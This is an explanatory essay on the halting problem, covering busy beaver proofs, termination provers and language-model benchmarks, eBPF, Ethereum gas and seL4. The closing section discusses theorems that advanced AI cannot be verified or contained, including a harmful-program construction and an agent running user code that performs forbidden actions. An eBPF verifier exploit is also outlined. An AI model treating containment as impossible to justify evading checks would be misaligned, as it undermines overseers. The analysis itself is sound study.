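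Other AI systems have fully settled whether some programs halt. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proved that all 140 remaining FRACTRAN programs of size 21 run forever, which completed the search for that size. In September, a contributor called prurq used GPT-6 and the theorem prover Aristotle to solve 21 of the 60 remaining machines with two states and five symbols (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, 2026).

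AI systems have also become good at the formal proofs this work needs. Blanchard and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI systems could prove 58% of the first 100 lemmas in the Coq proof for BB(4). Stérin (2026) reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could prove 258 of all 260 lemmas, and that 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals.

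Systems that search for proofs can keep shortening the list of undecided machines, but if they find no proof for a machine, one may still exist.

### Machines that search for a contradiction

A small Turing machine can search for a counterexample to a famous conjecture and halt only if it finds one. A 25-state machine does this for Goldbach's conjecture and a 744-state machine does it for the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof that either machine never halts would also prove the corresponding conjecture. A machine can also search for a contradiction in a set of axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but the axioms cannot be used to prove this.

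Most mathematicians accept the ZFC axioms of set theory as a foundation for their subject. Let M be a machine that checks every proof from these axioms and stops if it finds a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, M runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

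Nor can ZFC prove the value of BB(k), where k is the number of states of M:

1. Suppose that ZFC proved BB(k) = b for some number b.
2. M is still running after b steps. This is a finite calculation, so ZFC could prove it too, at least in principle.
3. From these two facts ZFC could conclude that M never stops, and therefore that ZFC is consistent, which it cannot prove.

The same argument works for every number larger than k, because we can add unused states to M. Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that any fixed set of axioms like these can therefore establish only finitely many values of BB(n), even though every value is a definite whole number.

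How early this happens depends on how small M can be. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine in 2016, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had reduced this to 432. In October 2026 the number fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and then 215. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* listed 215 as the record in early November. The people who found the 254-state and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and AI systems also helped to formalise the last three results in Rocq.

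One way to shrink the machine is to have it search a simpler theory for a contradiction. That theory must be consistent exactly when ZFC is, but its axioms can be much shorter. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) writes that the 230-state machine apparently uses a theory consisting of a single axiom schema, a pattern that generates infinitely many axioms.

ZFC can prove the values of the first five busy beaver numbers and, if it is consistent, cannot prove the value of the 215th or any later one. No one knows which is the first it cannot prove. Aaronson conjectures that it cannot prove the value of BB(20). ZFC could conceivably also be unable to settle whether Antihydra halts, but the only evidence for that is that no one has found a proof.

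### Unprovable in one theory, provable in another

The halting problem for the 215-state machine on a blank tape is decidable because it involves only one machine and one input, though people sometimes call it undecidable. If ZFC is consistent, the machine does not halt, but ZFC cannot prove this.

Such a limit depends on the axioms. If we add to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is consistent, the new theory proves in one line that the machine runs forever. The new theory still cannot prove whether a certain other machine halts, though we could add another axiom for that one.

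The difference is easier to see with a 192-state machine, because a proof already exists. The machine stops only if New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, is inconsistent. According to a project report quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a contributor found it on November 16, 2026, with the help of GPT-6 Astra. The model also devised a new argument that a related theory can interpret New Foundations, and Claude Fable 5.2 converted the argument into Lean.

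For decades nobody knew whether New Foundations was consistent. Randall Holmes announced a proof in 2010, and the Lean project *New Foundations is consistent* has since verified the difficult part. So we know the 192-state machine never stops. New Foundations cannot prove this, for the same reason that ZFC cannot prove it of the 215-state machine.

H is undecidable whichever axioms we choose. For any particular machine that runs forever, we could prove that it does by adding a true axiom, even if that axiom is just the statement that the machine runs forever. But, for the reason given earlier, no program can list enough true axioms to cover every such machine.

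## Tests of termination provers and language models

Termination provers now give the right answer for most of the C programs that researchers use to test them. In 2025 the best language models nearly matched the best of these tools. But when a program could run forever, the models usually failed to give a valid proof, even if their answer was right.

The tests ask whether a program stops on every input, which is even harder to decide than H.

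### Proving that a loop stops

The usual way to prove that a loop stops is to find a ranking function, which assigns an integer to each state of the program. The integer must not be negative while the loop is running, and every pass must lower it. An integer can fall only finitely many times before it becomes negative, so the loop must stop. Turing suggested a method of this kind in 1949.

In the following loop, `choice()` reads an input that can be true or false each time:

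```python
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if choice():
        x, y = x - 1, y + 1
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

Neither x nor y is a ranking function, because the second branch leaves x unchanged and the first raises y. Their sum does not work either, because the first branch leaves it unchanged. A tool can look for a combination ax + by instead. The first branch lowers this by a − b and the second lowers it by b. Both amounts must be at least 1, so a = 2 and b = 1 work, and 2x + y is a ranking function. If the loop starts with x = 3 and y = 2, the function starts at 8. It is at least 3 at the start of every pass, so the loop makes at most six passes, whatever the inputs.

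Some loops always stop but have no such ranking function. Suppose that the first branch replaces y with a number that the user types:

```python
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if choice():
        x, y = x - 1, read_number()
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

From x = 2 and y = 1, the user can make the loop run for a million more passes by typing a million. No whole number can be the ranking function's value at the start, because it would have to be larger than every number the user might type. The loop still stops, because the first branch always lowers x, nothing raises x, and y counts down between uses of that branch.

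### Combining several measures

In 2004 Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko proved that a tool can show a loop terminates by combining several simple measures instead of finding a single complicated one. The tool needs a finite list of measures that are never negative while the loop runs, and it must show that between any two passes, however far apart, at least one of them has fallen.

For the loop above, x and y are enough. If the program took the first branch at least once between two passes, x is lower at the later pass. Otherwise it took only the second branch, and y is lower.

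To see why this proves that the loop stops, suppose it ran forever. Color each pair of passes red if x fell between them and blue otherwise, in which case y fell. By Ramsey's theorem, some infinite set of passes has pairs of only one color. Along these passes, x would fall forever if that color is red, and y would if it is blue, but neither can fall forever.

The tool has to check all pairs of passes and not just neighboring ones, as this loop shows:

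```python
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if choice():
        x, y = x - 1, y + 1
    else:
        x, y = x + 1, y - 1
```

Every pass lowers either x or y, but the loop can alternate forever between x = 2, y = 2 and x = 1, y = 3. After two passes, neither x nor y has fallen.

Byron Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko used this result in Terminator, a tool that they described in 2006. It builds the list of measures as follows:

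1. It starts with an empty list.
2. It searches for a path of one or more passes through the loop that lowers none of the measures on the list. If there is no such path, the loop always stops.
3. If it finds one, it looks for a ranking function for that path alone, adds it to the list and returns to step 2. If it can't find a ranking function, it reports the path as a possible endless loop.

For the loop with `read_number()`, the tool might first find a path through the first branch and add x to its list of measures. It would then find that the second branch does not lower x, and add y. Every path lowers x or y, so the proof is complete. For other programs, the tool may keep adding measures forever.

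Cook and colleagues tested Terminator on device drivers, the programs that let Windows use hardware such as keyboards. Windows calls a routine in the driver when it needs something from the device, and the computer can hang if the routine never returns. Terminator could analyse code more than 20,000 lines long, with nested loops and pointers. The results showed that termination proofs for real system code could be automated, despite the theorem.

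### Proving that a program can run forever

A tool can prove that a program can run forever by finding a recurrent set. This is a set of states that the program can reach, where some input leads from each state to a next state that is also in the set. For the last loop above, the states x = 2, y = 2 and x = 1, y = 3 form a recurrent set.

The invariants in the busy beaver proofs are similar to recurrent sets, but those machines read no input while they run, so each state has only one successor. A program may be able to leave its recurrent set and stop, because proving that it does not always stop takes only one endless run.

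Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, used a C version of this loop as an example for language models:

```python
while i != 0:
    if i < 0:
        i = i + 2
        if i < 0:
            i = -i
    else:
        i = i - 2
        if i > 0:
            i = -i
```

From 6, the loop goes to −4, 2 and 0, and stops. From 5, it goes to −3 and then alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The odd numbers are a recurrent set, because adding 2, subtracting 2 and changing the sign all keep an odd number odd, and 0 is even.

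Every program that can run forever has a recurrent set, namely the states in one of its endless runs. If a loop always stops and reads no input while it runs, the number of passes left is a ranking function. But a tool can search only for sets and functions that it can describe and check.

### Results of the 2026 competitions

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests tools on C programs every year. Its termination category in 2026 had 2,146 programs, of which 1,346 always stop and 800 can run forever. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. The table gives the scoring rule.

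| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "always stops", correct | +2 |
| "can run forever", correct, and another tool confirms the evidence | +1 |
| "can run forever", correct, but no tool confirms the evidence | 0 |
| unknown | 0 |
| "can run forever", wrong | −16 |
| "always stops", wrong | −32 |

Under this rule, a tool should answer only when it is very likely to be right. If the probability that a program always stops is p, the answer "always stops" earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is above 16/17, or about 94%. The same threshold applies to the answer "can run forever" if the evidence is sure to pass.

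Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the three best tools. The fifth column covers the remaining programs, for which the tool gave no usable answer.

| Tool | Score (maximum 3,734) | Correct, earned points | Correct, evidence not confirmed | No usable answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 1,780 | 162 | 203 | 1 |
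| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 1,558 | 5 | 583 | 0 |
| AProVE | 2,077 | 1,011 | 42 | 1,093 | 0 |

PROTON's one mistake was to report that a program could run forever when it always stops. PROTON also won the category at SV-COMP in 2024 and 2025.

A tool earns points for a correct "always stops" answer even if no other tool has confirmed a proof of it. The competition has a format for such proofs, but too few tools can check them for the results to affect the score yet. According to Sultan and colleagues, PROTON first searches for evidence that the program can run forever and, if it finds none, relies on "high-confidence termination checks". Its score shows that these checks are usually right on the competition's programs, but doesn't prove that each program stops.

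The total score is also a poor guide to how many programs a tool can handle, because it weights four subcategories equally, whatever their size. The smallest, on arithmetic with individual bits, has 34 programs, and the largest has 1,630. A wrong answer of "always stops" lowers the total by about 505 points in the smallest but only about 11 in the largest. In the results of SV-COMP (2026), the tool Graves-CPA scored −994 overall because of its answers in the smallest subcategory, although none of its other three subcategory scores was negative.

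The best tool also depends on the kind of program. On 215 termination tasks from Linux device drivers, in a separate part of the competition, UAutomizer scored 201 out of 257 points and PROTON scored 37. On 32 tasks based on uthash, a library for storing and looking up data, PROTON scored 54 out of 64 and UAutomizer scored 0.

The other main contest, the Termination Competition, grew out of a demonstration in 2003. According to Termination Portal's *Termination Competition*, participants wrote problems on a blackboard, everyone typed them into their laptops, and a team shouted "solved" when its program succeeded.

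*termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 competition. AProVE, combined with the tools KoAT and LoAT, won the category for C programs by 12 points and found the only new proof there. T2, the first public release from the Terminator project, won the category for integer transition systems, which are programs reduced to arithmetic and jumps. The top four tools in that category finished within 25 points of one another.

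Progress was much faster in one category for string rewriting systems, which repeatedly replace one piece of text with another. The tool MnM found 131 new proofs in that category. In several other categories, no tool found any new proofs.

The competition also shows that termination provers make mistakes. AProVE gave one faulty termination proof in a string rewriting category. VeryMax and KoAT gave conflicting answers for one integer transition system, and the conflict was still unresolved when Frohn presented the results. Since 2007, some categories have had a version in which a separate program checks the tools' proofs.

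### Language models on 2,328 C programs

Sultan and colleagues gave five language models the 2,328 usable programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025. About two-thirds of the programs always stop. The models had to answer "always stops", "can run forever" or "unknown", and to give evidence for any answer of "can run forever". Sultan and colleagues scored the answers by the competition's rule, with a maximum of 4,079 points.

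They collected 20 answers from each model for each program and scored them in two ways. The first used one answer chosen at random. The second used ten and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers among them agreed.

| Model | Score from one answer | Score when ten answers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
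| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

In the 2025 competition, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third if they had entered and received the same scores. Small differences in score mean little because the same weighting applies. The 165 points between PROTON and GPT-5 equal about five correct "always stops" answers in the smallest subcategory.

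Requiring agreement helped mainly by making the models abstain. Qwen3-32B gained 2,670 points this way, although it gave no definite answer for 23% of programs. GPT-5's answers disagreed for only 3% of programs, so it had less to gain.

The tools ran on ordinary processors for at most 15 minutes per program, while the models' higher scores required ten separate answers per program, so the comparison does not hold computing resources equal.

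GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores do not show what current models can do. Newer models have settled some of the FRACTRAN programs and busy beaver machines described earlier, but we cannot infer from this how they would score on ordinary C code.

### Right answers with invalid proofs

The models' evidence was much less reliable than their answers. For a program that can run forever, a model had to draw a graph of an endless run, with program states as points and steps as arrows. UAutomizer then checked whether the program could follow that path.

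GPT-5 recognised about 98% of the programs that can run forever, and about 97% of its "can run forever" answers were right, by our calculation from the percentages that Sultan and colleagues report. But it gave valid evidence for only 41.4% of those right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 40.7% of its right answers, and the other three models for between 24% and 31%.

GPT-5 could still score well because most of the points do not depend on evidence. Correct "always stops" answers account for about four-fifths of the available points before the weighting.

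Formatting explains little of the failure, since all of GPT-5's graphs had the right format but many did not describe a possible endless run. The 41.4% figure may be somewhat too low, because Sultan and colleagues used only one checking tool, whereas the competition accepts evidence that any of several tools confirms. Evidence from conventional tools can also go unconfirmed. In 2026, no checking tool confirmed PROTON's evidence for 162 programs, at least a fifth of its correct "can run forever" answers.

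Sultan and colleagues also tested a simpler kind of evidence, a formula written by the model for the inputs on which the program runs forever. For the loop above, the formula is "i is odd". They used 40 short programs with at most two inputs, for which people had written the correct formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an equivalent formula 87% of the time and a valid graph for the same programs 80% of the time. On 40 programs with products or squares of variables, it gave an equivalent formula 77% of the time.

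These programs were much easier than the full set, where only about 40% of the graphs were valid. A formula is also harder to use as evidence than a graph. Sultan and colleagues checked each formula against a human-written answer. A new program has no such answer, so someone would still have to prove that it runs forever on the inputs the formula describes.

### What the scores can show

Even a perfect score would not conflict with the undecidability of halting, because a benchmark is a finite list of programs.

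Sultan and colleagues note that language models do worse than conventional solvers on some decidable problems, such as finding values that make a logical formula true, but nearly match them on termination. The more convincing of their two explanations is that the benchmarks for the decidable problems consist largely of artificially generated cases, while people contributed the SV-COMP programs from many sources. They also suggest that undecidable problems may suit language models better because such problems call for educated guesses instead of exhaustive search, but the undecidability of the general problem does not show how hard these particular programs are.

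The benchmark is also easier in one respect because every task needs a known answer, which excludes programs that nobody can settle. An accepted answer can still be wrong. For the 2026 Termination Competition, Jörg Endrullis submitted 16 string rewriting problems as examples that run forever without looping. According to Frohn, every tool found a verified proof that one of them always stops, and four tools found a loop in another.

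About a quarter of the programs in the study by Sultan and colleagues are in a group called product lines, and GPT-5 failed on these only 1.3% of the time. It failed on 15% of the largest group of programs that run several tasks at once, so it would have scored lower on a benchmark with more programs like these.

The programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to always stop averaged about 4,400 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), while those it wrongly judged to always stop averaged about 13,500. Longer programs may also be harder in other ways, so this difference does not prove that length causes the errors. Most benchmark programs are small and self-contained, so the results may not carry over to large software projects.

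The share of programs that can run forever affects how far we can trust an answer. GPT-5 wrongly reported that about 1.6% of the programs that always stop could run forever. If it had the same error rates on 10,000 programs of which only 100 can run forever, it would correctly identify about 98 of those but also wrongly flag about 160 others, so most of the programs it flagged would always stop.

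The programs and their answers were public before the tests. In SV-COMP, teams see how their tools perform on the tasks and can fix errors before the scored run. Termination Portal's *Termination Competition 2026* (2026) describes a similar period for fixing bugs. The tools' very low error rates therefore apply to programs on which their developers could already have found mistakes.

A language model might have seen the answers during training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the models did worse on longer programs and could write formulas in a format not available online. On a different benchmark, changing the names in the programs made no difference to the results. They also cite the invalid proofs as evidence against memorisation, but this argument is weak because a model that remembered only whether a program stops would also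 give the right answer and fail to prove it.

For a new program, nobody has a correct answer to compare with the model's. If the model predicts that the program can run forever and gives valid evidence, a separate tool can confirm the answer. Without such evidence, the user knows only how often the model's answers were correct for other programs.

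## Systems in use that accept only some programs

Linux, Ethereum and seL4 all guarantee that certain programs stop, although the general halting problem is unsolvable. Linux runs some programs only after a checker has approved them. Ethereum ends any run that uses up a budget set in advance. seL4's developers wrote one program and proved it correct.

### How Linux checks a program before running it

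The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the computer's memory and hardware. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel in a format called eBPF, such as programs that filter network traffic. An endless loop or a stray memory access in the kernel could crash the whole machine. When a user loads a program, Linux therefore runs a checker called the eBPF verifier, which must establish that the program uses memory safely and stops on every input. Terminator might search forever for a proof about a Windows driver, but the eBPF verifier must always either accept or reject a program, so there is a fixed limit on how much work it does.

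According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier starts at the first instruction and simulates every path through the program. It does not know the inputs, so it keeps a rough description of each register (a slot for one 64-bit value) and each place on the program's stack. The description includes

- whether the program has stored anything there yet, and if so, whether it is a number or a pointer, which is the address of something in memory,
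- the smallest and largest values it could have, and
- which of its bits are certainly 0 or certainly 1.

Suppose a program reads one byte, so the value is between 0 and 255, and then tests whether it is greater than 8. The verifier follows both branches, with the range 9 to 255 on one and 0 to 8 on the other. It allows the program to use the value as a position in a nine-byte buffer, whose positions are numbered 0 to 8, only on the second branch.

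The number of paths can double at every test, so the verifier skips those already covered by earlier checks. For example, if it has approved the rest of the program for all values from 0 to 255, it does not check the same instructions again for values from 0 to 8.

### Loops and the limit of one million instructions

The Linux kernel's BPF verifier examines at most one million instructions per program, according to the kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, and counts an instruction every time it simulates that instruction. If the verifier reaches the limit, it rejects the program. The verifier itself therefore always halts, as a reader noted in LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"*. Programs from unprivileged users can also contain at most 4,096 instructions.

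Before Linux 5.3, the verifier rejected every loop, and programmers had to write out each repetition or have the compiler do so. The verifier now accepts a loop if it can follow every pass to the end within the limit. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* describes a loop that scans a network packet's contents. The packet's length is a 16-bit number, so the loop could make up to 65,535 passes. At 20 instructions per pass, that would be about 1.3 million instructions, and the verifier would reject the program. If the programmer stops the scan after 100 bytes, the loop needs only about 2,000 instructions.

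For longer loops, a programmer can use the function `bpf_loop`, which repeats a block of instructions up to 2²³ (about 8.4 million) times. The kernel counts the passes, so the verifier doesn't have to simulate each one.

Such loops can still run for a long time. Two of them, one inside the other, could make 2⁴⁶ passes, which would take about 20 hours at a billion passes per second.

Another kind of loop has a cut-off that applies while the program runs. The cut-off was originally about 8 million passes, which an empty loop completed in 3 milliseconds. That could be too little time for a program waiting for another to release a lock, so a change to the Linux kernel replaced the count with a time limit.

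The verifier still simulates ordinary loops pass by pass. In *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, Zingerman (2026) proposed working out how each register changes from one pass to the next. If a counter goes from 0 to 999, the verifier could then check the loop body once for the whole range. Of 382 programs that had needed more than 10,000 simulated instructions, 89 needed less than half as many with this method, and another 54 needed 10–50% fewer. But the new version rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepts.

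### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

The verifier describes each register separately, so it can miss relations between them. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, one after the other. The first takes up s bytes, and the program allows the second at most 800 − s, so the second ends at byte s + (800 − s) = 800 at the latest. But the verifier tracks only separate ranges for the second record's start and length, each from 0 to 800. It adds the two upper limits, finds that the record could end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

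Code that never runs can also cause a rejection. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five safe programs, each with an unsafe operation on a branch that no input can reach. The standard verifier rejected all five. A modified version accepted them because it could detect that the values required for the branch were impossible.

Whether the verifier accepts a program can also depend on how the compiler translated it. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct program that adds 1 to a number, which the verifier rejects because of how the compiler translated it with optimisation turned off. The error message names the operation where the check failed, but the cause may be an earlier instruction, which the programmer has to find.

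These rejections come from a crude method, not from undecidability, since simple algebra settles the buffer example. A more precise method would make the kernel slower and more complicated.

Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed a form of proof-carrying code that leaves the difficult reasoning to a program outside the kernel. When the verifier cannot establish a safety condition C, it records the conditions P under which the program reaches that point. The outside program looks for a proof that P and "not C" cannot both hold, and the kernel checks the proof. In the buffer example, "not C" means that s + (800 − s) is greater than 800. The proof simplifies the sum to 800 and derives a contradiction. It has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

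With such proofs, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. In *Re*, a reply to the proposal, Starovoitov (2025) asked why Sun had counted 512 programs when the project's collection had about 1,500, and noted that many of the failures were similar. The 79% success rate may therefore not apply to other rejected programs.

These collections also do not show how often programmers have this problem. According to *Did you know?* (2023), most eBPF programs are too small to reach the limit of one million instructions, but the developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly adjust their code to satisfy the verifier.

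### Bugs in the checker

The verifier's approval is a guarantee only if the verifier is sound, and it has often had bugs. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities recorded from 2016 to 2025, mostly from the changes that fixed them. Of these, 520 were in the verifier and 1,851 were in the kernel code that supports eBPF programs while they run. The 520 include ordinary programming errors in the verifier as well as errors in its analysis of programs, so the count does not measure how many let an unsafe program through.

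One such bug, CVE-2022-23222, involved a function that returns either a pointer or, if it fails, 0. The verifier is supposed to forbid arithmetic on the result until the program has checked whether it is 0, but its list of forbidden cases omitted a new type of pointer. An attacker could copy the result to a second register, add 1 to the copy, and then test whether the original was 0. If the original was 0, the verifier treated the copy as 0 too, although it was 1. Multiplying the copy by 5,000 would then give 5,000, while the verifier still calculated 0. An attacker could use such a difference to read and write memory that the program should not be able to reach.

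Proof-carrying code moves part of this risk to the program that checks the proofs. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the roughly 5,000-line proof checker from Sun's proposal. The checker accepted some kinds of step without checking them, including one of the 33 steps in the proof for the buffer example. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted.

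They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and used Lean to prove that it accepts only valid proofs, uses memory safely, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. In their tests, Keel accepted every valid proof that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 that the old checker had wrongly rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall. Its guarantee still depends on the eBPF verifier generating the right condition and on the C compiler working correctly.

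Even a sound verifier would not show that a program does what its author intended. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that uses Claude Opus 4.6 to translate eBPF programs into Rust. The system found nine bugs in real programs that the verifier accepts, and the developers have confirmed and fixed eight. One kind of bug copies too many bytes of a string, which leaks whatever follows it in memory. The verifier can check that the copy fits in its destination, but not where the string was supposed to end.

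### Ethereum's fee for every step

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared record of accounts and run programs called smart contracts. The computers repeat one another's calculations to agree on the results, so an endless loop in one contract could stall the whole network. Ethereum prevents this with gas, a unit of computation. Every transaction must have a gas limit, according to *Gas and fees*, and every operation uses some of it. ethos.dev's *Ethereum Gas, Fuel & Fees* lists 3 gas for an addition and 5 for a multiplication.

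Suppose a contract contains an endless loop that uses 50 gas per pass, and someone calls it with a gas limit of 100,000. The run ends after at most 2,000 passes. The network then discards every change the run made and the sender loses all the gas, as the teaching notes *Gas* explain. If a run finishes normally, the sender gets the unused gas back.

Gas restricts memory use as well as running time, because the price of memory rises faster than the amount used. According to the same notes, 32,000 bytes cost 4,953 gas, and 320,000 bytes cost 225,312.

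In December 2025, an upgrade called Fusaka introduced a limit of 2²⁴ gas, or about 16.8 million, per transaction (Wahrstätter, 2025, *Fusaka Update*). This is enough for at most 5.6 million additions or, by the gas formula for memory, about 2.9 megabytes of memory.

The network adds transactions to its record in blocks, which also have a gas limit. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) reported in February that this limit had risen from 30 million to 60 million. Beiko (2026) reports in *Soldøgn Interop Recap* that developers agreed to raise it to at least 200 million after a further upgrade, Glamsterdam.

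With gas, nobody has to predict whether a contract will stop. The network runs the contract until it finishes or uses up its gas. Running out of gas does not show whether the contract would have stopped eventually, because a run that was about to finish is cut off in the same way as one that would have continued forever.

The drawback of gas is the fee, which users pay even for contracts that obviously stop. The fee is the gas used multiplied by a price that changes with demand.

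Gas also cannot ensure that a contract does what its owner meant. A contract can stop within its gas limit and still pay the wrong person. The limit can even cause a failure. Suppose a contract pays everyone on a list in one transaction, and each payment uses 30,000 gas. It works for 500 people but fails for 600, because 600 payments need 18 million gas, more than any transaction may use. If the contract has no other way to make payments, none of the 600 can be paid.

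The guarantee also covers only a single transaction. A contract keeps its stored data between transactions, so it can spread a long calculation over many of them. If storage were unlimited, a contract could run any Turing machine a few steps per transaction and make a payment only when the machine stopped. No procedure could then decide, for every such contract, whether it would make a payment after enough transactions.

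### seL4, one program with its own proof

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few functions that have to run with full control of the hardware. Its developers did not build a checker for other people's programs. They wrote a specification of what the kernel should do and proved, with the proof assistant Isabelle, that the C code does it.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives these figures for the original work:

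- The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which consists of instructions for a particular processor.
- The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and left out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel.
- The proof had 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of C that it covered. People wrote it by hand and a computer checked it.
- Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including the development of new methods and tools.

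A kernel should keep running as long as the computer is on, but each request to it has to end. The developers of seL4 proved that every request does, by reasoning about a simpler model that the C code provably follows. *seL4 & Family* (Andronick, 2018) also lists proven upper limits on how long the kernel can take, which are more useful than a guarantee that each request ends. The proof also rules out buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other common errors.

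In 2009 the proof connected only the specification and the C code. The seL4 project has since extended it to the machine code, so the result no longer depends on the compiler being correct. The project has also proved that the specification implies certain security properties. Not every property has been proved for every type of processor.

The seL4 proofs still assume that the hardware works properly and that the assembly code is correct. *What the Proofs Assume* argues that listing the assumptions explicitly is an advantage, because people then have to examine only a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. The specification may also omit something that users expect of the kernel.

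None of this helps decide whether any other program halts. An application running on seL4 can still loop forever, and a change to the kernel may require changes to the proof.

The table compares what each system gives up relative to a procedure that would decide halting for every program and input.

| System | What it gives up | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | approving every program that stops | approved programs stop and use memory safely, if the verifier is sound | rejected safe programs, including at least 403 of the 512 in Sun's test |
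| Ethereum's gas | letting every run finish that would stop eventually | every transaction ends | a fee for every step, and the loss of all the gas if it runs out |
| seL4 | a method that works for all programs | one kernel follows its specification and completes every request, if the assumptions hold | about 25 person-years for the original kernel and proof |

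## Arguments that AI systems cannot be verified or contained

Several authors have argued from the halting problem that nobody can verify or contain an advanced AI system. Most of their theorems are correct, but they rule out only procedures that give the right answer in every case. Verifying one system requires only a proof about that system, such as the one the developers of seL4 produced. The main dispute is whether anyone could produce such a proof for an advanced AI system.

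### Cohen's proof about viruses

The model for these arguments comes from computer security. Cohen (1984) studied viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs, and showed that no detector can tell exactly which programs are viruses. *Cure of Computer Viruses* illustrates the proof with a program called contradictory-virus:

1. It runs the detector on its own text.
2. If the verdict is "not a virus", it infects another program.
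3. If the verdict is "virus", it infects nothing.

The diagonal proof for the halting problem also applies to virus detection, with infecting in place of stopping, so any detector either misses some virus or raises a false alarm. A detector that may raise false alarms can catch every virus by flagging every program that is able to change another program.

Cohen (1984) names three conditions under which protection against viruses may be possible: programs share nothing, the system limits both what they share and how far it can spread, or the system cannot run information as a program. Cohen considered only limited sharing practical. All three restrict the system instead of improving the detector. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, calls defence infeasible only "in large classes of systems". Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless"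 and recommends redefining the problem and looking for methods that work well in practice.

### The containment theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). The journal version (2021) has the same proof.

They treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. They then define two functions:

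- Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people, and "false" otherwise.
- Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm(R, D) is "true", and allows it otherwise.

Control must therefore block every harmful run and allow every harmless one.

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, whose input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans(), a program that harms people and takes a finite time.

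Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I. As with the file-deleting program described earlier, a correct Harm would decide H, so Harm cannot exist. Control cannot exist either, because we could compute Harm's answer by checking whether Control blocked the run.

Alfonseca and colleagues say that the checker, Harm, would have to simulate the program R in isolation. Their proof does not depend on how Harm works, so it also covers a checker that analyzes the program's text instead.

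This proof concerns a fixed-program problem, since only the input to HaltHarm varies. HaltHarm is essentially a universal program with a harmful last step. The theorem shows that no procedure can decide which inputs lead this one program to cause harm, which is a stronger result than showing that no procedure can judge all programs.

HaltHarm is, however, easy to recognize as dangerous. It harms people whenever T stops at once, so an inspector can reject the whole program after considering one such input. But no procedure can identify exactly the inputs on which HaltHarm is harmless.

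### Which AI systems resemble HaltHarm

To apply the theorem to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine can take, and that R's language contains the operation HarmHumans() (their Assumption 2). They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

For the argument to work, R must be able to carry out any computation and then perform the harmful operation if its input specifies it. The ability to run any computation is not enough by itself. Suppose an interpreter runs programs in a language that can express any computation but cannot delete a file. Its halting problem is as hard as H, but it never deletes a file, whatever program it runs.

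Some real systems come close to this. Pérez-Acle notes that language models with tools submit code that reads data, calls interfaces or acts in sequences. Suppose an agent runs any program a user supplies, with no limit on time or memory, and those programs can perform a forbidden action. A user can then supply a version of HaltHarm with any T and I, so no procedure can decide exactly which requests lead to the forbidden action, even if we know every line of the agent's code. This is the best case for the conclusion of Alfonseca and colleagues, and it shows that the theorem can still apply to one particular system.

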